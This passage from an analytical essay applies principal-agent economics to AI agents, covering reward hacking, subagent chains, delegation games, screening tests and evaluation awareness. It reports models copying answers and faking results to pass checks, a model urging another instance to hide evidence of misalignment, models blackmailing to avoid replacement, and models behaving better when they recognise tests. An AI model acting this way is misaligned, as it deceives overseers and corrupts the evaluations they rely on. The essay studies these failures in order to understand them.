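METR's estimate was 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A principal who checked only whether tasks were finished would credit the model with jobs more than twenty times as long as a principal who rejected the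 cheating would.

The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same software, although METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects such rates. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents that included a model trying to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealment makes correction harder, so these attempts partly resemble strongly strategic behaviour, though they are much less extreme than disabling an off switch.

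*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) was designed to measure the kind of cheating that had interfered with METR's measurements of ability. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, in a closed environment where an honest solution was always available. The instructions did not mention cheating or oversight. Software logged every command and file access, and a separate program recomputed the right answers, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit.

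In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a file in the folder that contained the answers and copied them out, finishing in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with invented results. In its written reasoning, it described this as a sensible use of limited time.

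Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6 per cent. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's attempts. Because all of their later training differed, Thaman treats the result as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploits, but not as proof that it caused the gap.

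He also made the tasks harder without adding new loopholes. No model's rate fell. R1-Zero's rose to 22.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8 per cent, although the second increase is too small to be statistically significant on its own. Models seem to take shortcuts more often when honest work takes much longer than cheating, which is also when a principal has most to gain from delegating. Closing the loopholes with restricted file access, stricter checks and similar measures cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

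All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the samples were small. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to exploit one setting does not predict what it will do in another. A model that scored zero on Thaman's standard tasks may therefore still exploit loopholes elsewhere.

### How far language models fill the gaps

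Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 about systems like the boat, which had no information about what a race was for, but current language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what people want. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said, and that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. He thought developers might soon be able to use such a model's judgement as an adequate stand-in for human values. If so, designers would no longer have to foresee every contingency, because the agent could work out most of the missing terms.

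Current models' ability to infer what users want is a serious objection to the analogy with incomplete contracts. The user who wants to make $1 million on a retail platform doesn't have to forbid selling recalled heaters, because the model can work out that she wouldn't want that. Two of the reasons for incompleteness in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's table, failures of foresight and the cost of drafting, therefore apply much less.

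Models still miss many unstated requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Labelbox, tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests, most of which looked simple. For example, a user who asks an agent to free up space by deleting old documents does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the requests. That figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only requests that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed.

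Barnett distinguished between instructions that fail to capture what a person wants and an agent that is not motivated to follow them, and he claimed progress only on the first problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) helps to separate the two. It altered the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. The agents were told to follow the specification, to stop and report any flawed test, and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent in a comparable set of shorter, self-contained problems.

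Wording made a large difference on the shorter problems. In a version where the tests contradicted each other, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent. Under looser instructions, the model may have believed that the user cared most about passing the tests, so much of its cheating may have been a misreading that clearer instructions corrected. On the corresponding software projects, however, strict instructions only reduced the rate from 66 to 54 per cent. The users' wishes were explicit there, so a failure to guess them cannot explain the remaining cheating. Letting the agent flag the task for a human and stop cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

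Some researchers at AI companies are fairly optimistic about recent models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike considers alignment increasingly solvable and lists test-case hacking as one of the faults of early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, nonetheless rates most current models as "pretty well aligned". Zhong and colleagues found that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. But METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came after all of these, show that the problem can return in a new model from a leading developer.

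Better inference thus helps most when the principal has a clear wish that she failed to write down. It helps less when the agent has learned to pursue a score, or when the developer could not measure the right thing. It also cannot recover a preference that nobody has formed. The retail user may never have considered how much profit she would give up to avoid pestering her customers, and the agent will have to decide before she does. Even a perfect understanding of her wishes would not tell the agent what to do when the developer or the platform wants something else.

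## Robot teams, several principals and chains of subagents

Delegation can fail even when everyone involved has the same goal. In cooperative multi-robot research, one designer builds a whole team, such as the robots in a warehouse, and gives every robot the same goal, so no robot gains anything by shirking or lying. The team must still work out which robot should do which task and detect when a robot has stopped doing its share.

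### Dividing work among robots with one goal

Many teams divide the work by auction. *An overview of incentive contracting* (Kraus, 1996) describes a well-known method called the contract net protocol. An agent with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it to the others. Agents that are free compare the announcements they receive and bid for the tasks that suit them. The manager picks a winner, called the contractor, then monitors the work and processes the result. A bid can include information that only the bidder has, such as its location and remaining battery charge. Because all the agents have the same goal, they report this information truthfully, and nobody has to pay them to bid or to do their best.

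Honest bids do not guarantee a good division of the work. Suppose two robots must divide two tasks, and each can take only one. The table gives the energy each robot would need for each task.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 4 | 9 |

If the manager auctions task A first, robot 1 wins it with a bid of 3, and robot 2 has to do B at a cost of 9, for a total of 12. The best assignment gives B to robot 1 and A to robot 2, for a total of 9. Every bid was accurate, but robot 1's bid for A did not reflect the added cost of leaving B to robot 2. Using robot 1 for A saves 1 on that task but adds 4 to the cost of B. Auctioning B first would have produced the best assignment, but the manager cannot know this before seeing the bids.

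The manager could instead collect all the costs and compute the cheapest assignment. That takes more communication (20 robots and 20 tasks need 400 estimates), and wrong estimates can lead the manager to choose a worse assignment. If a locked door that no robot has discovered raises robot 1's true cost for B from 5 to 10, the assignment that looked best costs 14 and the one that looked wasteful costs 12. Wrong estimates do not always matter this much. Kraus describes simulations by Malone and colleagues in which computers shared jobs over a network, and large errors in the estimated job times did little harm.

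A robot may also break down after it has won a task. In the 1990s the roboticist Lynne Parker developed ALLIANCE, a control architecture that handles such failures without requiring robots to diagnose their own faults. Each robot regularly broadcasts what it is working on. It also keeps a number for each unfinished task, which Parker called its motivation, and starts the task when the number passes a threshold. The number rises slowly while a teammate reports working on the task, and faster once the teammate has gone silent or taken too long. Parker called this impatience, and she added acquiescence, which makes a robot give up a task after trying for too long without success. So if a robot with a broken gripper keeps reporting that it is moving a box, a teammate will eventually move the box instead.

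ALLIANCE infers failure largely from elapsed time, so it can mistake a slow robot for a broken one. If impatience grows too quickly, robots take over work that was going well, and if it grows too slowly, they leave stalled work undone. The designer of an honest team therefore still faces a version of the monitoring problem. There is no moral hazard, because no robot has an incentive to shirk, but the robots still have private information, cannot see everything their teammates do, and can coordinate badly.

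The multi-robot literature shares some problems with economics, as well as the word "contract", but very little of it uses principal-agent theory. Kraus explains that researchers on cooperative systems assume an agent with nothing else to do will readily take on a task and do it as well as it can, so they have no need for incentives. They concentrate on splitting up tasks, matching them to agents and combining the results.

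### Contracts between agents with different owners

Economic contracts become useful when the agents have different owners and no reason to help one another. Kraus adapted these contracts from economics and game theory for this case. In her models, the manager is the economists' principal and the contractor is their agent. A contractor in the contract net either does a task or doesn't, but Kraus's contractor also chooses how much effort to put in. The manager wants the contractor to choose well without having to watch it.

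She considers barter, in which one agent helps another in return for future help, but an agent that can help today may never need the other's help. She therefore proposes a monetary system for agents, in which the profits can go to the agents' owners.

In her main example, two companies run cleaning robots in neighbouring cities, such as Tel Aviv and Ramat Gan. One company's robot has to collect rubbish far from its teammates but close to the other company's robots, so it offers the job to one of the other company's robots. This contractor can work at low, medium or high effort (e = 1, 2 or 3), and its utility is 17 − 10/r − 2e, where r is its pay. If it refuses, it will do maintenance instead, which gives it a utility of 10. The least pay it will accept is therefore 2 for low effort, 3⅓ for medium and 10 for high.

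High effort costs so much more that the manager robot does best with medium effort. It offers what economists call a forcing contract, which pays 3⅓ if the amount of rubbish matches what medium effort would collect, and nothing otherwise. This works because the amount collected depends only on effort. If it also depends on how the rubbish is spread, which nobody knows in advance, the manager robot can't infer effort from the amount, just as the landlord can't infer it from the harvest alone.

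Kraus's contracts require designers to build agents that value money, and someone to make sure that the manager pays, because the reward comes after the work. Kraus suggests that reputation may be enough when the same agents meet repeatedly, but that a single encounter may need outside enforcement, such as making the manager's owner answerable to the contractor's owner. The robots were an illustration, and she expected working ones to be at least a few years away.

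### Delegation games

In Kraus's examples, each robot faithfully pursues the goals its designer gave it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) allows agents' goals to differ from their principals' as well as from each other's. In a delegation game, each principal delegates to one agent, and only the agents act. Their combined actions determine two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals.

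In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront. The table lists car 1's score first.

| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
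| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car scores more on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it and score 3. If they split up, the average score would rise to 4, but the car on the beachfront would get 2 instead of 3. Neither car has a reason to take the beachfront unless they take turns or compensate each other.

These scores reflect speed and comfort, but the passengers may care about something else, such as the view. In the paper's terms, a control problem occurs when an agent fails its own principal, and a cooperation problem occurs when agents fail to work well together. Either can arise from a lack of alignment, meaning that preferences differ, or from a lack of capability.

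| | Alignment failure | Capability failure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A car takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the scenic route | A car takes the beachfront because it cannot calculate the best route |
| Cooperation | Each car wants the autobahn to itself | The cars cannot plan and communicate well enough to avoid congestion |

The paper defines a measure from 0 to 1 for each of the four. Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Doubling every score in a utility function, or adding 10 to each, leaves the preferences unchanged, so the paper shifts and rescales the principal's and agent's functions to a standard size before measuring the distance between them. If û is the principal's rescaled function and u the agent's, individual alignment is 1 − ½‖û − u‖. It ranges from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

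Individual capability is 1 − ε, where ε measures how far the agent falls short of its best response to what the other agents do. The measure is relative to the agent's own goals, so a car that pursues the wrong goal as well as possible still scores 1.

Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the welfare of the whole group, giving more weight to agents with stronger preferences. Collective capability measures how much the agents gain by working together. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Let w₀ be the agents' average score in the worst equilibrium, and let w* be the highest average they could reach. If none of them makes individual mistakes, agents with collective capability δ achieve an average of at least w₀ + δ(w* − w₀). In the route example, w₀ is 3 and w* is 4, so δ is 0 if both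 cars take the autobahn and 1 if they manage to split up. The value of δ doesn't depend on whether they do so through communication, commitments, norms or institutions.

The four measures can vary independently, so good control does not guarantee good cooperation. The paper proves that principals can lose an arbitrarily large share of the welfare available to them even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly competent. For example, suppose two online sellers earn $100 each if neither advertises and $1 each if both do. If only one advertises, that seller earns $101 and the other earns nothing. Two loyal and competent agents will both advertise, because advertising earns each seller more regardless of what the other does. Their principals will then earn $1 each instead of $100. High collective alignment does not prevent such losses either. The paper constructs a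 family of games in which collective alignment approaches 1 while the principals lose almost everything they stood to gain.

Even if the agents cooperate perfectly and each is perfectly aligned with its principal, they may not maximise the principals' total welfare. The paper's theorem guarantees only a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Suppose two users want the same appointment, which is worth $100 to one and $10 to the other. If the first user's agent scores it as 1 point and the second's as 5, agents that maximise their total score will give it to the second user. This is Pareto-optimal, since moving the appointment would hurt that user, but it wastes $90 of value. According to the paper's introduction, solving all four problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. But its theorem implies that the agents' scores must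 also weigh the principals correctly against each other.

The main theorem bounds the principals' welfare loss in terms of how well each agent is aligned with its principal, how much welfare the agents lose, and how far their scales differ. Another result uses collective alignment to bound the gap between the best achievable average and an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome. For the two cars, this gap runs from 4 to 6 because they cannot both have the autobahn to themselves.

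In simulations on small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Capability was also much harder to estimate from observed behaviour, because an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved, and the better outcomes may never occur if the agents always play the same way. A company that runs a supplier's agent alongside its own would have the same difficulty working out why a negotiation went badly.

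### Subagents and the common-law rule

Delegation games pair each principal with one agent, but real arrangements are more complicated. Kolt notes that one agent may act for several people, whom the law calls coprincipals, and that agents often appoint subagents. The same party can also hold several roles in one transaction. Suppose a shop's agent appoints a subagent to arrange deliveries, and the subagent also works for a courier company. The shop owner can no longer assume that the subagent is looking for the cheapest courier.

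Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Generally, though, an agent may not appoint one, a rule lawyers express in the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"). Kolt gives two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if something the principal has said or done gives the agent reason to believe she consents. The agent may also do so in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, when it cannot reach her and must act to protect her interests.

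The user who wants to make $1 million on a retail platform has said nothing about subagents. If she chose a product that its developer advertises as a team of specialised agents, she has arguably consented to that team. It is much less clear that she has consented to her agent finding a stranger's agent online and giving it her customer list. The emergency exception might cover a safety recall while she is asleep, but it should be read narrowly. Any human reply is slow compared with software that works in seconds, so if slowness alone counted as being unable to reach her, the exception would cover almost every delegation.

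AI agents can already appoint others. Kolt cites AutoGPT, a rudimentary early agent that could create other agents to help with its tasks, and a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. He asks whether a subagent should make disclosures only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal, and which of them it should favour if their interests conflict. The principal is poorly placed to judge because she may know much less about the subagent than the appointing agent does. Kolt thinks the common law offers some guidance but probably not a complete answer.

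### Hidden information inside a team of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper by Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, applies the economic theory to these teams. In the systems it discusses, a supervisor agent splits up a task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. This makes the supervisor the subagents' principal, although it is usually also an agent for a person.

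The paper gives several reasons why the supervisor knows less than its subagents. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each subagent fills its own window with documents and search results that the supervisor never sees. Nobody can easily read a model's reasons from the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The supervisor may also see little or none of a subagent's written reasoning.

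A human principal has limited time, and delegation is pointless if checking the work takes longer than doing it. A supervisor agent can run for longer, but its context window cannot hold everything that all its subagents have read, and language models tend to lose track of information in long texts. The paper acknowledges that future technology might let supervisors see more, but argues that if a supervisor could observe everything without spending time or resources, there would be little reason to delegate.

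The argument about information is convincing, but hidden information does no harm if every subagent reports truthfully and shares the supervisor's goals. The paper therefore also needs evidence of conflicting goals, for which it cites studies of scheming. In one set of simulations, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

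The paper uses the term moral hazard for cases where a deployed model secretly works against its principal, which AI researchers have called "covert subversion". It uses adverse selection for cases where a model hides its real goals until it has won trust or been released, known as "deferred subversion". Adverse selection occurs before a contract is signed and moral hazard after, so the classification depends on finding an equivalent moment for an AI model. The paper suggests the moment when the developer releases the model to the public, but acknowledges that the idea of a contract is poorly defined here. For a subagent that exists for only a few minutes, the moment when the supervisor assigns the task might be a better choice.

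Most of the evidence concerns models deceiving people, and Rauba and colleagues present scheming between AI agents as a concern for the future. They call for research on mechanisms that would lead subagents to reveal their abilities and work towards the supervisor's goals, but they do not test any. Such mechanisms usually include payments or penalties, which affect a subagent only if it cares about them.

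Many failures in teams of AI agents occur without any scheming. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study in which roughly one in three failures came from poor coordination between agents. Agents lost sight of the task, withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, or acted inconsistently with their own stated reasoning.

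In their example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The chatbot passes the request in plain prose to a booking agent, without mentioning the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Both agents were trying to help, as were the robots in the auction.

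As a remedy, Reid and colleagues recommend a form with fixed fields. If the chatbot leaves the airport blank, the booking agent can see the gap, stop and ask. But a form only covers what its designer thought to include, so it works best for routine requests. It would do little for an instruction as open-ended as "make $1 million".

### Authority and accountability along a chain

When a subagent appoints further subagents, the user may never deal directly with the agent that finally acts. Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for such chains. They want AI agents to form them through competitive bidding in open markets, much as in the contract net. They observe that existing multi-agent systems lack ways to enforce accountability.

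Tomašev and colleagues say that authority should shrink at each step, so an agent that hands on part of a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The user's shop agent might control a $100,000 account, but the subagent that buys advertising needs only that month's advertising budget, and the one that analyses sales needs only read access to the records. If an attacker takes over the sales subagent, the money is safe. Tomašev and colleagues also want limits on which permissions an agent may hand on, because an agent can be competent to use a tool without being able to judge who else should have it.

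Narrow permissions do not ensure that a subagent understands what the work is for. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders people carry out without thinking. Current AI agents generally comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a slightly wrong or harmful instruction because nothing in its own part of the work looks unusual. Someone can exploit this by dividing a harmful project into tasks that look harmless. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context.

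Their rule for accountability closely follows the Restatement. If agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C, B answers to A for C's work as well as its own. B must check C's work and send A a signed record of the check. If C's mistake causes a loss, A claims against B, and B claims against C.

This works for one or two steps, but a user cannot reasonably be expected to audit an agent many steps away, and in a long chain there may be nobody she can hold responsible. Tomašev and colleagues call this an accountability vacuum. They propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority.

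Both options have drawbacks. An AI agent can meaningfully accept liability only if a person or company with money backs it. Asking the principal restores the consent that courts look for under the common law, but it interrupts the work. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them out of habit, and that a person without real control can end up in the chain merely to take the blame. The proposal has not been tested experimentally, so it is unknown how often a chain should stop for approval.

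### How small losses add up

Long chains also lose accuracy. Suppose that each hand-over has a 98 per cent chance of passing on the user's instruction intact, that errors are independent, and that no later agent corrects them. The chance that the instruction survives ten hand-overs is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. After 20 it is 67 per cent, and after 35 slightly below half. Each agent would look reliable if its hand-over were tested separately, even though almost one job in five would go wrong in a chain of ten hand-overs.

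This is a problem for another proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, which is to keep dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. Smaller parts are easier to check, but more of them may mean more hand-overs. They recognise that delegation has overheads and suggest that an agent should do short, low-risk tasks itself.

Reid and colleagues cite a study of systems with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

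The independence of agents' errors is also doubtful. Reid and colleagues report an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Shared weaknesses can make the simple calculation too pessimistic. If ten copies of one model all fail on the same 2 per cent of instructions and handle the rest correctly, 98 per cent of jobs will pass through the whole chain without error.

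Checking is less effective when the reviewer shares the other agents' weaknesses. If a reviewer examines every hand-over and catches nine errors in ten, the error rate per hand-over falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent, and the chance that an instruction survives ten hand-overs intact rises from 82 to 98 per cent. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the other agents and catches only four errors in ten, the chance rises to just 89 per cent. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend using different models for the work and the review, and checking the final result against the user's original request. An agent that checks only its own piece will not notice if the instruction changed before it arrived.

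## Screening: choosing an agent before delegating

A principal who picks a reliable agent has less to check later, but hidden information makes the choice difficult. In screening, the uninformed side acts to draw out what the other side knows, as when an insurer offers a choice of deductibles. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) distinguishes this from signalling, in which the informed side does something costly to prove its quality, as a used-car dealer does by offering a guarantee.

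### A qualification that separates workers

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. Suppose, rescaling Spence's figures, that an able worker is worth $200 to the employer and a less able one $100. The employer pays $200 to anyone with a certain qualification and $100 to everyone else. The qualification costs an able worker y dollars in fees, time and effort, and a less able worker 2y, because she finds the course harder. To isolate the signaling effect, Spence assumes that the course teaches nothing useful.

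An able worker will take the course if 200 − y is more than 100, so y must be below 100. A less able worker will stay away if 200 − 2y is less than 100, so y must be above 50. The course therefore separates the two types when y is between 50 and 100.

| Cost to an able worker (y) | Able worker's pay after the cost | Less able worker's pay after the cost | Who takes the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 120 | Both |
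| 70 | 130 | 60 | Able workers only |
| 120 | 80 | −40 | Neither |

If qualifying costs 40, everyone qualifies, and the employer soon discovers that some of the workers he pays $200 are worth only $100. If it costs 70, every qualified worker he hires turns out to be able, which confirms his beliefs, so he keeps paying the higher wage.

The arrangement can be wasteful. Raising y from 60 to 90 costs able workers more and gives the employer no new information. If half the applicants are able and no qualification exists, a competitive employer pays everyone the average of $150, which is more than the $130 an able worker keeps when y is 70.

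The course separates the two types only because it costs them different amounts. If it cost both types y, both would take it when y was below 100 and neither would when y was above 100, so no level of difficulty would separate them. Spence calls it his critical assumption that the signal costs less able workers more. Insurance deductibles work for a similar reason, since customers who expect more accidents also expect to pay the deductible more often.

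### Tests in place of qualifications

An AI agent pays no fees and does not choose between wage offers, so principals rely mainly on tests before deployment. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognise tests, such tests inform release decisions and supply most of the evidence in developers' safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Developers run most of the tests. A user who wants an agent to run her shop can try it on a few tasks but otherwise depends on published results.

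A test separates good agents from bad ones only if the bad ones find it harder to pass. Tests of ability often meet this condition. A model that cannot repair a program will usually fail a test of program repair unless it cheats, as several models did in METR's and Thaman's tests.

A screening test works only if it is harder for unreliable agents to pass than for reliable ones. Tests of whether an agent keeps to its instructions do not reliably meet this condition. Suppose a model would send spam to a shop's customers if it thought this would raise sales. If it is tested in a simulated shop and can tell that the shop is simulated, it can leave the customers alone until the test ends, which may be no harder for it than for a model that would never send spam. Stricter rules do not help if the unreliable model can follow them during the test just as easily. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated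 as Principal-Agent Problems* therefore calls for screening that distinguishes superficial from robust alignment.

A test can lose much of its value for screening if unreliable models recognise it. Suppose that one candidate model in ten is unreliable, and that reliable models pass a test 95 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 30 per cent. A model that passes then has a 3.4 per cent chance of being unreliable, compared with 10 per cent before the test. If the unreliable models recognise the test and also pass 95 per cent of the time, the chance stays at 10 per cent, so the principal learns nothing from the result, though it may reassure her.

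### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run.

Later models have shown much higher rates. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November 2026, concern awareness that influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*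 (cheema, 2026) puts the rate at 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, and criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

These studies measured different things, so their figures cannot be combined into a growth rate. The trend is also uneven. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so recognition may not have fallen. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the rate among Chinese models rose from near zero to close to that of American models within a few months.

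Awareness matters for screening only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. The clearest sign that it does comes from a forum post, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), which its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. An examiner who saw only the 7 per cent would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats on that task when the prompt doesn't mention a benchmark.

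Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite pattern. All six of their models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether agents respect warnings. According to Infobae, the models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they guessed this, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, in which case they may have mistaken a genuine warning for a trick. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, whereas telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

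A test can therefore reject a good agent as well as admit a bad one. *EvalDetectBench* suggests this might also happen when a model behaves badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. But the advantage of guessing correctly also supports the original worry, since a model that can identify what the examiner wants is more likely to provide it. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

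Other researchers have found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify the aspect of awareness measured.

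A buyer could still use Hsu and Arnesen's test to compare models, even though it misstated how often each would fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores in the test tended to behave better in production. The test may not stay useful, though. Spence's employer can learn over many rounds of hiring what a qualification is worth, but OpenAI warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

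### Competence on a new task

A test can also mislead when the model isn't concealing anything. Spence noted that a characteristic may signal ability for some jobs but not others, because the costs of acquiring it may correlate with only some kinds of ability. Similarly, a high score on a programming benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can negotiate with a manufacturer or judge which gadgets will sell.

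The remedy here is to make the tests more like the job. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which developers take anonymised conversations from a recent deployment and have a candidate model write the next reply. Because the conversations are a representative sample of real use, the chance of finding a rare failure depends largely on how many the developer runs. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a shop agent that handles 1,000 orders a day would make it about once a day, but 100 tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The developer would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

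Tests built from past conversations cannot cover work that nobody has yet delegated, such as carrying out the whole instruction to make $1 million. The model may also still be able to tell that it is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tools' responses even when the conversation is real. A larger sample helps to catch rare mistakes, but it will not expose a model that recognises every test case and behaves well in all of them.

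### Asking for human input as a signal

If a misaligned system gives up no more than an aligned one to pass ordinary tests, a better signal would be behavior that requires it to give up more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a strongly strategic system's willingness to seek human input. When a person replaces the system's preferred action with their own, a badly aligned system loses more than a well-aligned one, which loses little because it would usually have chosen a similar action.

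Suppose an aligned system loses 1 point of its own reward when it is overruled and a misaligned one loses 10, and either gains extra freedom worth 5 points from a record of asking. The aligned system will ask and the misaligned one will not, just as only able workers took the course when y was 70.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the main objection themselves, which is that the misaligned system can choose what to ask about. It could consult the shop owner about the colour of the packaging and the wording of the returns policy, where being overruled would barely affect its aims, and then buy fake reviews without asking. It would look conscientious if the examiner only counted its questions. They think a more complex design that also accounted for the content of the questions might work, but they do not supply one. The examiner would need some idea of which decisions the system had reason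 to conceal, which is close to the information the signal was meant to reveal.

Counting permission requests would also have been misleading for GPT-6 Astra, which in AISI's simulation both asked for permission and attacked outsiders more often than the other models. Its requests were not evidence of restraint, though this does not mean that it asked strategically.

### What a developer can do that an employer cannot

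Developers can examine a model in ways that no employer can examine a job applicant. They can start each test with a fresh copy that, unlike an applicant, has no memory of earlier interviews. They can also run the same case a thousand times, change one sentence and run it again, which is how peralice could attribute the fall in cheating to a single line. Customers get the same model that passed the tests, although they may give it different instructions and tools.

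Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that this activity distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use in all six models it examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the best measure of this activity in each model correctly identified which was which more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An employer cannot do the same to a job applicant in an interview, but the technique requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models do not normally have.

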